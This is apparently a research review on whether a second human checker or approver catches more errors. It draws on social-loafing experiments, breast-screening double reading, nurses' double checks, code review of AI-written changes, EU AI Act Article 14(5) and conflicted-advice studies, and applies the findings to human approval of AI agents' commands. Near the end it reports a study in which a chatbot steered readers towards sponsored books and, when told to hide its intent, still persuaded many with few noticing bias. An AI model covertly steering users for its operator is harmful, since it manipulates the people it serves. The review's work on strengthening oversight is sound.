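Skitka counted errors but did not measure how much effort each person made, so her results can't show whether the partners made less. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey measured this in a later experiment at the Technical University of Berlin, reported in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*. They had 36 people, nearly all students, run a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. While ordering chemicals and changing coolant, participants could check 144 diagnoses made by an automated controller. A full check meant opening two sensor readings within a few seconds.

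Some participants worked alone. Others believed that the person at the next workstation was checking the same diagnoses and that only the pair's joint result would count. The last row of the table is a calculation that assumes partners skip checks independently of each other.

| | Diagnoses fully checked, out of 144 |
|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112 (78%) |
| Each partner in a pair | 85 (59%) |
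| The two partners together | 125 (87%) |
| The two together, if each had checked as much as a person working alone | 137 (95%) |

Each partner checked about 25% fewer diagnoses than a person working alone. The pairs' lead of 13 checks over one person was not statistically significant, and Cymek and colleagues conclude that social loafing can fully cancel the benefit of a second person. The averages suggest that it cancelled about half of it. By the break-even calculation, a pair would do no better than one person if each partner made about 32% fewer checks. With so few pairs, the experiment can't distinguish a small gain from none.

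The trend over time is more worrying, because the pairs were clearly ahead for only about the first eight minutes. After that, people working alone checked slightly more and people in pairs slightly less, and the pairs' lead nearly disappeared. Yet both groups reported feeling similarly motivated and accountable for the task, so an organisation probably couldn't detect such a decline in checking by asking its reviewers.

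The controller made no errors in that experiment, so the results measure people's effort rather than how many errors they caught. Two earlier studies from the same line of research, from 2007 and 2013, found that people who thought they were sharing the task made fewer checks and had a higher risk of missing failures. People working alone did so well in those studies that pairs had little room to do better.

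Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, compared three arrangements in two experiments. Some people worked alone. Others shared the monitoring with a partner and expected the researchers to evaluate only the team's performance. The rest also had a partner but expected feedback on their own performance.

When only the team's performance counted, each partner found 25% fewer failures than a person working alone, and the pair did no better than one person. When partners expected individual feedback, they checked about as much and found about as many failures as people working alone, so the pair caught more than one person would have.

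Participants were due to receive the feedback only after the experiment, so it can't have taught them to check better during it. Expecting feedback was enough to improve their checking, which makes individual feedback a promising remedy for social loafing and a cheaper one than a third reviewer.

Giving such feedback to people who approve an agent's commands would be harder. An approval log records that two developers clicked "approve", but usually nobody learns which harmful commands they missed unless something breaks. The organisation would need to plant commands it already knew to be harmful or safe, and count both misses and false alarms.

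### Checking after someone else

A second approver often receives a request that the first approver has already approved. The check is *blinded* if the first approver's results are hidden from the second, and *nonblinded* otherwise.

Cymek and Manzey (2022) studied pairs of people who checked chemical products one after the other. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) reports that second checkers in that study who saw that the first person made almost no errors checked less often as time went on, and therefore missed more of the remaining defects than people who did the whole check alone.

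The second checkers had correctly learnt that their colleague rarely left anything for them to find. Hiding the first verdict would remove that reassurance. Sending the second checker the items that the first rejected would also keep bad items from becoming rarer in the second review. For an agent's commands, the second approver would receive some that the first had already refused, which would add the work of reviewing those twice.

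Checkers don't always slacken, however. In *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, Bertović (2016) ran two experiments on evaluating the kind of data inspectors use to find hidden flaws in components, such as those used in the nuclear industry. In one, people who believed that someone else would repeat their inspection put in as much effort as people working alone. In the other, some second checkers heard that the first inspector was more experienced than they were. These checkers performed better, although Bertović had expected them to do less.

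Bertović suggests that methodological limitations may explain these results, or that people were making up for shortcomings they expected in a partner. Another possibility is that hearing about a colleague's experience has less effect than watching that colleague get nearly everything right. Developers who have worked together for years would be closer to the second situation. Bertović notes that inspectors in small companies are also likely to know each other, which makes independence hard to achieve.

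### Checking after a machine

In Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch's own experiment, the first checker was a robot. Students spent about 90 minutes looking for defects in 320 images of circuit boards. One group worked alone. The other received boards on which an industrial robot had apparently already marked the defects, and had to correct its mistakes. The marks were perfect on the first 240 boards, but on the last 80 they left out five of the 24 defects.

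Among the 42 students whose results were analysed, those working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of the five unmarked defects, while those working alone found 4.2 of the same five.

The images were blurred except where the student moved the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board students inspected. Both groups uncovered around 90% of the average board, spent about the same time on it and rated their own effort as high. Cymek and colleagues suspect that the students working after the robot kept searching as usual but paid less attention to what they saw. If so, the time a second reviewer spends on a prompt, or whether they scrolled to the end, would not be reliable evidence of a real review.

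The evidence for the difference is fairly weak. The reported *p*-value of 0.029 looks like it came from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07. Students also signed up for one of two separately advertised studies, one of which mentioned working with a robot, so the two groups may have differed from the start. And the students with the robot had just gone through 240 boards without encountering any unmarked defects, while the others had been finding defects throughout. They may have become less attentive because unmarked defects were rare rather than because they were sharing the task.

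The robot did not really inspect anything, so the study also doesn't test how people respond to a real AI system's errors. Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues hypothesize in *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams* that people who follow AI recommendations mindlessly are loafing in much the same way.

Together, the robot and the students found about 98% of the defects, compared with about 80% for people working alone, even though the students with the robot were less attentive. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects, and the students found two-thirds of the other five. If they had been as attentive as the people working alone, they would have found only about one more defect in the whole session.

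### When bad items are rare

Two reviewers might also help with the tendency to miss rare targets. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes experiments by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the trials contained one and 30% when only 1% did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that trained radiologists and airport security officers are affected too.

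If each of two people misses 30% of rare targets and their misses are unrelated, together they miss 9%, which is close to one person's miss rate when targets are common. But if each person catches 25% fewer targets because they share the task, as in Cymek's 2018 experiments, the pair misses about 23%.

Both figures depend on the reviewers' misses being unrelated. *Errors in visual search* did not test pairs, but it suggests that people miss clearly visible targets almost entirely at random and miss harder ones more consistently. A second look should therefore help most with obvious errors. For harder ones, pointing both reviewers to the part of a command that people tend to overlook could help more than adding a third person. A simple intervention of this kind removed some of the consistent errors in the visual search experiments.

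### Groups that decide together

Two people can also discuss a decision instead of checking it separately. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared groups and individuals who used AI advice to assess whether defendants would reoffend. The groups made fairer decisions as measured by accuracy equality, which requires equal accuracy across categories of defendant.

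This kind of fairness doesn't measure how many of the AI's errors the groups caught. A group that is right 60% of the time for every category of defendant meets the criterion, while a more accurate group that is right 70% of the time for some categories and 80% for others does not. The groups were also willing to give the AI more credit for correct decisions, which gives little reason to think that discussion made them more sceptical of it.

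A field experiment on a child protection algorithm offers more encouraging but less direct evidence. *Better Together?* (2025) suggests that the tool may have succeeded partly because teams made the decisions, since groups can pool information that no single member has. The researchers could not compare teams with individuals, so they relied on daily changes in team size. Staffing and workload may have changed daily too, which makes it hard to tell what an extra team member contributed.

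### A useful second person and a nominal one

McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023), in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, reviewed nine studies from outside healthcare. Two people did not detect errors better than one in any of them. Two of the studies concerned aviation and three chemical manufacturing, so the review probably includes some of the crew and Berlin experiments and shouldn't count as nine further failures. Its verdict is also too pessimistic for pairs who expect individual feedback, since Cymek found that they did catch more. Double checks have sometimes worked in hospitals too. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* reports results in which a double check caught every wrong vial, while a single check caught 54%.

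A second approver is therefore likely to be nominal if the organisation records only that two people signed. The best-supported improvement is to make each person answerable for their own misses. The evidence for hiding the first verdict is weaker, because Bertović's second checkers did well despite knowing something about the first inspector. Hiding it would still be sensible where the first reviewer is usually right, because the second then has most reason to relax. Giving reviewers the power to block an action also seems worthwhile, though Skitka's experiment can't show whether her co-pilots would have done better with it.

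All of this evidence comes from short sessions. In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks*, the robot experiment's researchers say that motivation tends to fall much further in long, routine shifts with little monitoring or feedback, and that they want to test this in real workplaces with skilled workers. The decline among the Berlin pairs within 48 minutes also suggests that longer shifts would be worse. However, real reviewers may have more reason to be careful, since an engineer who approves the deletion of a live database may have to explain it to colleagues, while a student loses nothing when a simulated plant fails.

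The prospect of feedback could also lose its effect. Cymek's participants expected to hear at the end of the experiment how they had done. A developer who is told that someone is scoring their approvals, but hears nothing for six months, may stop believing it.

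## What has happened where second checks are routine?

Breast-screening programmes, hospitals and software companies routinely use second checks, so their records cover much longer periods than the hour or so in which laboratory partners began to slacken. The screening and hospital evidence comes from work done either without automation or with AI that supports a doctor. Only the software evidence includes people reviewing the work of AI agents, and they reviewed proposed code changes, not individual commands.

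| | Breast screening | Hospital medication | Code review |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who checks** | Two radiologists | Two nurses | One or more colleagues of the author |
| **Does the second person see the first verdict?** | Depends on the programme | Nearly always | Usually |
| **Who settles disagreement** | Either reader can recall the woman, the two agree, or a third reader decides | The two nurses | The author and reviewers, by discussion |
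| **What researchers measured** | Cancers found, recalls, cancers that appeared later | Medication errors | Merges, reversals, comments |

### Double reading in breast screening

In many European countries, two radiologists read each screening mammogram (an X-ray of the breasts). Each judges whether to clear the woman until the next round or recall her for more tests. Clearing a woman who has cancer is like approving a bad AI action, and recalling a healthy woman is a false alarm.

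*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* measures what the second radiologist added in 99,013 screens. The second radiologist did not know what the first had decided.

| | First reader | Both readers | Added by the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Women recalled** | 2,928 | 3,540 | 612 |
| **Cancers found** | 616 | 698 | 82 |
| **False alarms** | 2,312 | 2,842 | 530 |

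Adding a second reader increased the number of cancers found by 13%, or about one extra cancer per 1,200 mammograms. The second reader produced 6.5 false alarms for each extra cancer, compared with 3.8 per cancer for the first reader. The 13% may overstate the value of a second reader, because the first readers worked in a programme where someone else would also check. Radiologists working alone might have found more than the 616 cancers that the first readers found.

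Taylor and Potts pooled 17 studies of double reading in *Computer aids and human second reading as interventions in screening mammography* and found that a second reader raised both the number of cancers found and the number of recalls. *Two systematic reviews to compare effects of double reading*, also by Taylor and Potts, reports that double reading with arbitration, in which a further reader settles disagreements, raised the odds of finding a cancer by 2% to 15% and lowered the odds of recall by 4% to 8% (95% confidence intervals).

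Recalls can fall because the arbiter also reviews cases that only the first reader wanted to recall, and can dismiss some false alarms. Diagnostic Imaging's *Double Reading with Arbitration Improves Cancer Detection from Mammograms* describes the same pattern among 805,206 women at 33 screening centres. The effect on recalls varied a lot between studies, though. In one study in the European Commission's guideline evidence (2019), double reading, with or without consensus or arbitration, roughly doubled the odds of a false alarm.

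AuntMinnieEurope's *Double reading mammograms* reports a less favourable comparison, in which single reading caught 80.4% of cancers and double reading caught 85.7%. Two readers who each missed 19.6% of cancers would together miss only 3.8% if their misses were unrelated, but double reading missed 14.3%. By the formula for two approvers, this corresponds to a correlation (ρ) of about 0.66. This estimate is rough because the catch rates are pooled from studies that may differ, and because an arbiter sometimes overrules a reader who was right. Still, it suggests that two trained people looking at the same image miss many of the same things.

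An organisation could apply the arbitration rule to AI agents with fairly little extra work. If two approvers disagree about 2% of commands, a third person has to read only those. That person won't see commands that both approvers wrongly accept.

### The MASAI trial

MASAI is a randomised trial of AI-supported breast screening in Sweden. In the intervention group, an AI system scored each mammogram for risk from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

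Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. They followed 105,915 women to count *interval cancers*, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screen and before the next one, or within two years if there is no next one. The table's number of cancers found at screening comes from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review that summarises an earlier report from the trial.

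| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| **Cancers found per 1,000 women** | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| **Interval cancers per 1,000 women** | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| **Share of cancers caught at screening** | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| **Share of women without cancer correctly cleared** | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists found more cancers in the AI-supported group, with no more false alarms, and did 44.2% less screen reading. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises the trial's interim analysis, in which recalls were slightly more common with AI (2.2% against 2.0%) but false alarms were 1.5% in both groups.

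The fall in interval cancers could be chance, so the trial didn't show that AI-supported reading prevents them. The confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more interval cancers than with standard reading. That was within the limit of 20% more that Gommers and colleagues had set in advance for accepting AI-supported reading.

Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group, but that group had only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. So most of the extra cancers probably would not have been found before the next screen. Finding them early may have helped some of those women, but others may have had a cancer that would never have harmed them. Both kinds count as successes in the 80.5% catch rate.

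MASAI does not isolate the effect of a neutral adviser, because it changed several things at once. The AI sorted the cases, which decided how many people would read each one, and it also advised those readers. A radiologist who knew that a mammogram had scored 10 had reason to search it harder, even without help finding the suspicious area. The comparison group also had two readers rather than one unaided overseer.

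Most women in the AI-supported group had fewer human readers than women in the control group. If each reading counts equally, a 44.2% cut in reading means that only about one in nine mammograms in the AI-supported group had two readers. The trial is therefore better evidence for moving second reviewers to risky cases than for adding them everywhere. To isolate the effect of the AI's advice, researchers would have to keep the number of readers the same and randomly show or hide the AI's findings.

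*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes two other studies, in which software advised radiologists. In AI-STREAM, a study in South Korea, where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000 women without significantly changing recalls. Taylor and Potts found that older software had no significant effect on the number of cancers found and raised the odds of recall by 9% to 12%.

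The other study, ScreenTrustCAD, tested AI as a separate reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the radiologists did not see the AI's results, and that a high AI score sent the mammogram to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it. One radiologist plus the AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists, and possibly more (ratio 1.04, 95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). This is good evidence that an AI can replace one of two human reviewers when it judges separately and people settle the disagreements. However, developers had large sets of images with known outcomes for this task, and they rarely have comparable data for an agent's commands.

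### Nurses' double checks

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it, especially if an error could be dangerous. In an *independent* check, the second nurse works out the details without being influenced by the first. In a *primed* check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for example by reading out the dose and asking the second to agree.

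Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, had observers watch 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. Of the 3,563 doses for which the hospital required a double check, 3,296 (92.5%) received a primed check, 231 (6.5%) received an incomplete check or none, and 36 (1.0%) received an independent check. The nurses knew someone was watching, which if anything should have made them more careful.

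The odds of an error were 11% lower when nurses completed the required check, but the difference was not statistically significant. The confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher, so the result is consistent with a useful benefit or none. The study also included only 36 independent checks, far too few to show whether they work.

For the other 1,577 doses, a double check was optional, and nurses chose to do one 416 times. The odds of an error were 29% lower for those 416 doses, and the errors that did occur were potentially less severe. Perhaps nurses who choose to ask for a check want to know whether the dose is right, rather than just wanting the signature they need when a check is required. But Westbrook and colleagues did not assign the checks at random, so the nurses who asked may also have been more careful in general.

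Double checks took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses. A hospital that requires them for thousands of doses uses a lot of nursing time on a procedure that nurses rarely carry out independently.

Koyama and colleagues (2020) reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence to recommend how, when or whether hospitals should double check. They rated only three as good. One of these, based on 1,058 doses in Finland, found 56% lower odds of an error with double checking. Another found no significant difference, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the rules. None of the 13 measured harm to patients.

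The largest trial in the review, from 1992, covered 129,234 doses on three wards for older patients. Recorded errors were 2.12 per 1,000 doses with two nurses and 2.98 with one. However, the researchers relied on charts and voluntary incident reports to count errors. Koyama and colleagues cite studies in which errors occurred in 20% to 25% of doses, so the trial probably missed nearly all errors. A second nurse may have reduced only the errors that people record.

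One of the three good studies planted errors and randomly assigned 43 pairs of nurses to give a simulated patient a drug that required either one check or two. Nurses who double-checked always noticed when they had the wrong drug, which seems to be the result behind ECRI's favourable figures on wrong vials. But the two groups handled different drugs, insulin and midazolam, and nurses may take more care with insulin however many checks are required. Only 33% noticed a wrong dose with a double check, compared with 9% with a single check.

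The same study found that independent checks caught both kinds of error more often than primed ones. Koyama and colleagues blame confirmation bias for the weakness of primed checks. They also mention that people tend to defer to authority, which can stop a junior nurse from correcting a senior one.

Two people can talk through a step together and both miss a mistake in it. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, nurses' double checks stopped none of the 29 errors that could still have been prevented at that point. In 14 of those cases, the nurses went over the incorrect step without recognising it as wrong.

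*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a later review, lists reasons why nurses skip checks, including interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the check is unnecessary. It also warns that a documented check may not have been independent. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices' *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* accepts that good studies are scarce, but argues that hospitals should still use independent checks judiciously. That position fits the evidence better than requiring independent checks for thousands of doses when only 1% receive them.

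A developer can prime a second approver just as easily, for example by asking, "This only removes stale branches, can you approve it?", which suggests the answer before the approver has checked. Approving without checking would be harder if the request form left out the developer's explanation and asked the second approver to state which branches the command would delete.

### Code review when AI writes the code

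A *pull request* is a proposed set of changes to a shared code project. Colleagues can comment on it and approve it before someone *merges* it into the main version. If the change turns out badly, someone can *revert* (undo) it.

Software offers much less evidence than screening on whether a second reviewer catches more. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes code review as a way of detecting defects and spreading knowledge, but one of the papers it cites for this is titled *Code reviews do not find bugs*. It also cites a 2014 study of three open-source projects by McIntosh and colleagues, which concerns how much of the code people reviewed and how actively they took part, rather than whether changes with two reviewers have fewer defects than changes with one.

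A study by He and colleagues looked at code review in a mid-sized software company where AI greatly increased the amount of code. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, average monthly output rose from 21.2 pull requests to 44.3.

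The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while its number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Any human review** | 89% | 68% |
| **A human review with a written comment** | 39% | 21% |
| **Human approval without a comment** | About 50% | About 50% |
| **An automated AI review** | 19% | 84% |

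The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but silently approved about twice as many as before. Silent approval isn't always rubber-stamping, since a good change may need no comment. But a reviewer who has twice the work and writes the same number of comments probably isn't doing twice as much careful reading.

If these percentages apply to the same periods as the growth in volume, the number of pull requests with no human review rose about ninefold. The AI reviewers may have caught some of the defects that people no longer looked for, but they may also have encouraged people to look less. He et al. could not separate that effect from the effect of the heavier workload.

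Despite all this, the usual indicators barely changed. The merge rate drifted down from 91% to 85%, which the researchers call essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. Allowing for how busy they were, developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

A steady merge rate says little about care because it is an approval rate. Reverts are more informative, since they happen after something has gone wrong, but they depend on more than the quality of review. With *p* for the share of proposed changes that are bad and *c* for the catch rate, write *s* for the share of merged bad changes that someone notices and reverts. Then, ignoring reverts of good changes:

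reverts as a share of proposed changes = *p*(1 − *c*)*s*

Three invented cases give the same result:

| | *p* | *c* | Bad changes merged | *s* | Reverts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before** | 10% | 80% | 2% | 50% | 1% |
| **Better code, weaker review** | 5% | 60% | 2% | 50% | 1% |
| **Same code, weaker review, fewer bad changes noticed** | 10% | 60% | 4% | 25% | 1% |

The second case would be good news about the AI's code, while the third would mean that twice as many bad changes were getting through. The revert rate can't distinguish them. He and colleagues point out that their measures miss defects, incidents and poor maintainability, and that growth in the number of pull requests lowers the share that are reverts. They conclude only that quality did not suddenly collapse. To measure its catch rate, a company would have to plant known defects or have someone re-examine a random sample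 of merged changes.

The company may also be unusual, since it was keen on AI and didn't limit spending on the tools. But reviewers elsewhere seem to be commenting less too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with AI-related projects. By June 2026, their reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of the early-2024 level for changes that used AI and 46% for other changes. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with it.

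Results from other projects are mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most open-source pull requests written by a person with AI closed without an explicit review. But in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from four of the five agents studied drew more comments than those written by people. He and colleagues also found about 9% more human comments on AI-written changes than on other changes by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. So reviewers don't necessarily treat AI code more casually than human code. At that company, the larger problem seems to have been that people had less attention to give to either kind.

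### The two-person rule in Article 14(5)

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act will legally require a second check for remote biometric identification. The Act defines this as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. The rule applies to the *deployer*, the organisation using the system. According to the text reproduced by Blue Note Logic, both people who verify a match must have the necessary competence, training and authority.

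The rule covers only some uses of facial recognition. In the European Commission's examples, it covers a system that identifies someone by comparing a picture from the internet or a security camera with an indexed database. It does not cover a camera at a stadium entrance that checks visitors against a list of banned people, because visitors have to step in front of it. The rule also excludes systems that only verify that a person is who they claim to be, and some tools that Commission guidance describes for sorting material from a crime scene without matching anyone to an external database.

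EU or national law can exempt areas such as law enforcement and border control from the rule. A false match in these areas could do more damage than in most others, for instance by leading to a wrongful arrest.

Article 14(5) provides for no arbiter, so the deployer can't act on a match if either of the two people rejects it. Requiring both to agree should stop more false matches than a single reviewer would, but it should also reject more true ones.

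The duty applies from December 2027, so nobody can have measured its effect yet. Nurses' double checks are probably the closest warning. The children's hospital also required two people, and two almost always took part, but they rarely made separate judgements. A regulator who inspects only signatures would not see whether the judgements were separate. Deployers could reduce the risk by recording each person's verdict before either sees the other's, and by occasionally including pairs of faces known not to match.

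## Does a neutral adviser correct a first adviser who has a stake in approval?

The first person to recommend an AI system's action may benefit if it is approved, whereas a nurse who misreads a dose or a radiologist who misses a tumour gains nothing from the error. An employee may need the action to go ahead to meet a deadline, and a company that sells the system benefits when customers approve what the system proposes. A second adviser then has to correct a deliberate slant as well as honest mistakes, and the first adviser may change their advice once they know about the second.

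*Conflicted advice and second opinions* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2015) tested both effects in four experiments with real payments. In these experiments, people advised other people, without AI or automation.

### The dot experiment

Each adviser saw a grid of 900 dots, 301 of them filled. The person receiving the advice saw only nine of the dots, three of them filled, and had to estimate how many were filled in the whole grid. They earned a $5 voucher if their estimate was within 10 of the correct number.

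The first adviser knew the right number but had a conflict of interest. They earned $5 if the advisee guessed up to 99 too high and $10 if the guess was at least 100 too high. The neutral second adviser was independent in two senses. They earned $5 if the advisee was accurate, so they had no stake in a wrong answer, and they didn't see the first adviser's advice. They didn't know the right number, but they could study the whole grid for as long as they liked. Advisees knew what each adviser stood to earn.

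In the first experiment, 47 of the 146 conflicted advisers knew that a neutral adviser would also give an opinion. The other 99 either were the only adviser or didn't know about the second one. Of those who knew, 78.7% gave biased advice, meaning a number at least 10 dots too high, compared with 50.5% of the others. The advisers who knew exaggerated by 173 dots on average, and the others by 105.

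Advisees still did better with two advisers. Of those with both, 48.0% were accurate, compared with 29.2% of those with only the conflicted adviser. Advisees with both gave the neutral adviser about twice as much weight as the conflicted one. Their estimates were about 43 higher when the neutral adviser's number was 100 higher, and about 22 higher when the conflicted adviser's number was 100 higher. So they discounted the conflicted adviser but did not ignore them, even though they knew this adviser would profit from a high guess.

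The extra exaggeration did not visibly reduce advisees' accuracy, which was 48.9% when the first adviser knew about the second and 47.1% when the first adviser didn't. But with about 50 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 10 or 15 points.

Advisees could also have won the voucher by ignoring both advisers. Three of the nine dots they saw were filled, which suggests 300 out of 900, and that estimate was close enough to win. But they could not know that their nine dots were typical, so perhaps the neutral opinion helped partly by making them more confident in what they could see.

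### When the second opinion is optional

In the second experiment, some advisees could buy the neutral opinion for $2. Their first advisers knew about this option but not whether the advisee would use it. A possible second opinion increased the first advisers' bias about as much as a certain one. They exaggerated by 173 dots on average, compared with 183 when the advisee was certain to get a free second opinion and 112 when there was no second adviser.

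Most advisees (71%) bought the second opinion. Of those who did, 48.4% were accurate, compared with 20.0% of those who declined and 21.5% of advisees who had no second adviser. A 28.4-percentage-point increase in the chance of winning a $5 voucher is worth about $1.42, which is less than the opinion cost.

Advisees who trusted the first adviser were less likely to buy a second opinion, although the advice they had received was no better. Sah and Loewenstein suggest that having a second opinion available but not using it could be the worst arrangement, because the first adviser becomes more biased and nothing corrects the bias. The 25 people who declined a second opinion did about as badly as those who couldn't get one. The experiment therefore doesn't show that having the option hurt them, but 25 people are too few to rule that out.

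### When it restrains the first adviser

The third experiment varied how much the neutral adviser knew and how much their opinion cost. Some neutral advisers knew the right number, while others saw the grid for only ten seconds. The first adviser knew which kind was available and at what price.

| Neutral opinion on offer | First adviser's average exaggeration | First advisers who gave biased advice | Advisees who bought the opinion | Advisees who were accurate |
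|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert, 50 cents** | 70 dots | 45% | 79% | 80% |
| **Expert, $3** | 115 dots | 60% | 48% | 46% |
| **Ten-second look, 50 cents** | 142 dots | 67% | 53% | 16% |
| **Ten-second look, $3** | 157 dots | 75% | 18% | 9% |

A reviewer with no stake in the answer is of limited use if they can't find out what it is. First advisers exaggerated less when the neutral adviser was an expert, but the effect of price alone on exaggeration could be chance. Of the advisees who bought the cheap expert opinion, 98% were accurate, and they seem to have ignored the first adviser. Only 30% of the neutral advisers who had a ten-second look came within 10 of the right number, as did 30% of the advisees who bought their opinion for 50 cents.

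This experiment had no group without a second adviser, so it doesn't directly show that a cheap expert makes the first adviser more honest than having no second adviser. The average exaggeration was 70 dots, well below the averages of 120 and 112 for sole advisers in the first two experiments. But 45% gave biased advice, almost the same as the 46% of sole advisers in the first experiment.

The fourth experiment tested whether the chance of repeat business would restrain first advisers. This time they didn't know the right number either, and they earned $5 for an accurate guess or $8 for one that was at least 100 too high. Half of the 632 first advisers heard that they might advise on several grids and that the advisee could switch advisers after each one.

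When there was only one round, first advisers who knew about a second opinion exaggerated by 70 dots on average, compared with 46 for sole advisers. When repeat business was possible, first advisers exaggerated by 31 dots and sole advisers by 37, a difference that could be chance. So the prospect of losing the advisee seems to have cancelled the harmful effect of the second opinion. The evidence for this is borderline, though (*p* = 0.07), and across all 632 advisers the second opinion made no significant difference to the advice.

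The increase in bias therefore appeared clearly in the first two experiments and only partly in the fourth. The benefit was more consistent. A free neutral opinion raised the share of advisees who were accurate by 19 percentage points in the first experiment, 23 in the second and 19 in the fourth. However, one team ran all these experiments with the same grid, so they are weak evidence about other kinds of advice.

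### Why a second opinion might increase bias

Sah and Loewenstein think a second opinion gives the first adviser an excuse, because someone else is looking after the advisee. In the second experiment, advisers who knew the advisee would get a free second opinion rated exaggeration as less unethical than sole advisers did. They also scored higher on a scale of profit-maximising motives in the first two experiments, and in the first this score statistically accounted for the extra bias. But one of the scale's five statements was "I exaggerated my recommendation", so the score partly measures the bias it is supposed to explain.

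Another possibility is *strategic exaggeration*, in which the adviser inflates a number further because they expect the neutral opinion to pull the estimate down. Sah and Loewenstein doubt this because bias was highest when the second opinion was poor or expensive, and so gave the adviser the least to counteract. Their argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because fear of exposure could have outweighed the incentive to exaggerate when the neutral adviser was an expert.

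Which explanation is right matters for AI. An excuse only affects an adviser who would otherwise feel some guilt, but a system trained to win approval could learn to exaggerate strategically without having a conscience.

### Disclosing the conflict instead

Requiring the first adviser to declare their stake is cheaper than adding a second reviewer, but disclosure alone may leave most advisees inaccurate. Sah and Loewenstein's advisees always knew about the conflict, yet only 21% to 29% of them were accurate when they had only the conflicted adviser.

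Other experiments suggest that disclosure can make matters worse. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) summarise several of their own in *The Limits of Transparency*. In one, by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from better-informed advisers, who profited if the estimate was too high. Advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose this conflict, and the estimators didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it, so advisers earned more with disclosure and estimators earned less. When the same researchers repeated the test with house prices in Pittsburgh, disclosure again cost the estimators money.

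Their follow-up studies found signs of both explanations for increased bias. Some advisers exaggerated more after disclosing a conflict of interest, as if to offset how much they expected people to discount their advice, though a smaller group exaggerated less. Participants also judged misleading advice less unethical if the adviser had disclosed the conflict first.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can also make bad advice harder to refuse. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain had advisers recommend one of two die rolls for prizes. The better roll was worth more than twice as much on average, but conflicted advisers got a roll of their own only if the other person chose the worse one. Among people advised to take the worse roll, 52% took it when the adviser did not disclose the conflict and 81% when the adviser did.

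People who heard the disclosure trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it. Refusing could have implied that they thought the adviser was corrupt, or made them seem unwilling to help. They followed the bad advice less often if they could choose in private or had time to think first. It also helped if an outside source told them about the conflict without the adviser knowing. A developer whose colleague says "my bonus depends on this going out today" might feel the same pressure, so it could be better for the approval system to show the conflict than for the colleague to announce it.

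Disclosure seems to work better alongside a neutral opinion. In another study by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, people took a single conflicted adviser's word almost at face value, but gave it less weight when they also had a neutral adviser. According to Loewenstein and colleagues, this worked only if people knew which of the two advisers was biased, the biased advice was clearly biased, and both opinions arrived at the same time. If an overseer reads an employee's recommendation on Monday and the security team's on Tuesday, the last condition isn't met.

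### AI advice with a commercial stake

Recent experiments show that a chatbot can steer people towards its operator's products, and that disclosure does little to prevent it. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book, and randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. When people used an ordinary search engine that ranked those books first, 22.4% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% when they used a chatbot instructed to promote them.

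Warning people and labelling the books "Sponsored" lowered this to 55.5%, but this drop could be due to chance. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, 40.7% still chose a sponsored book, and only about 15% reported noticing bias.

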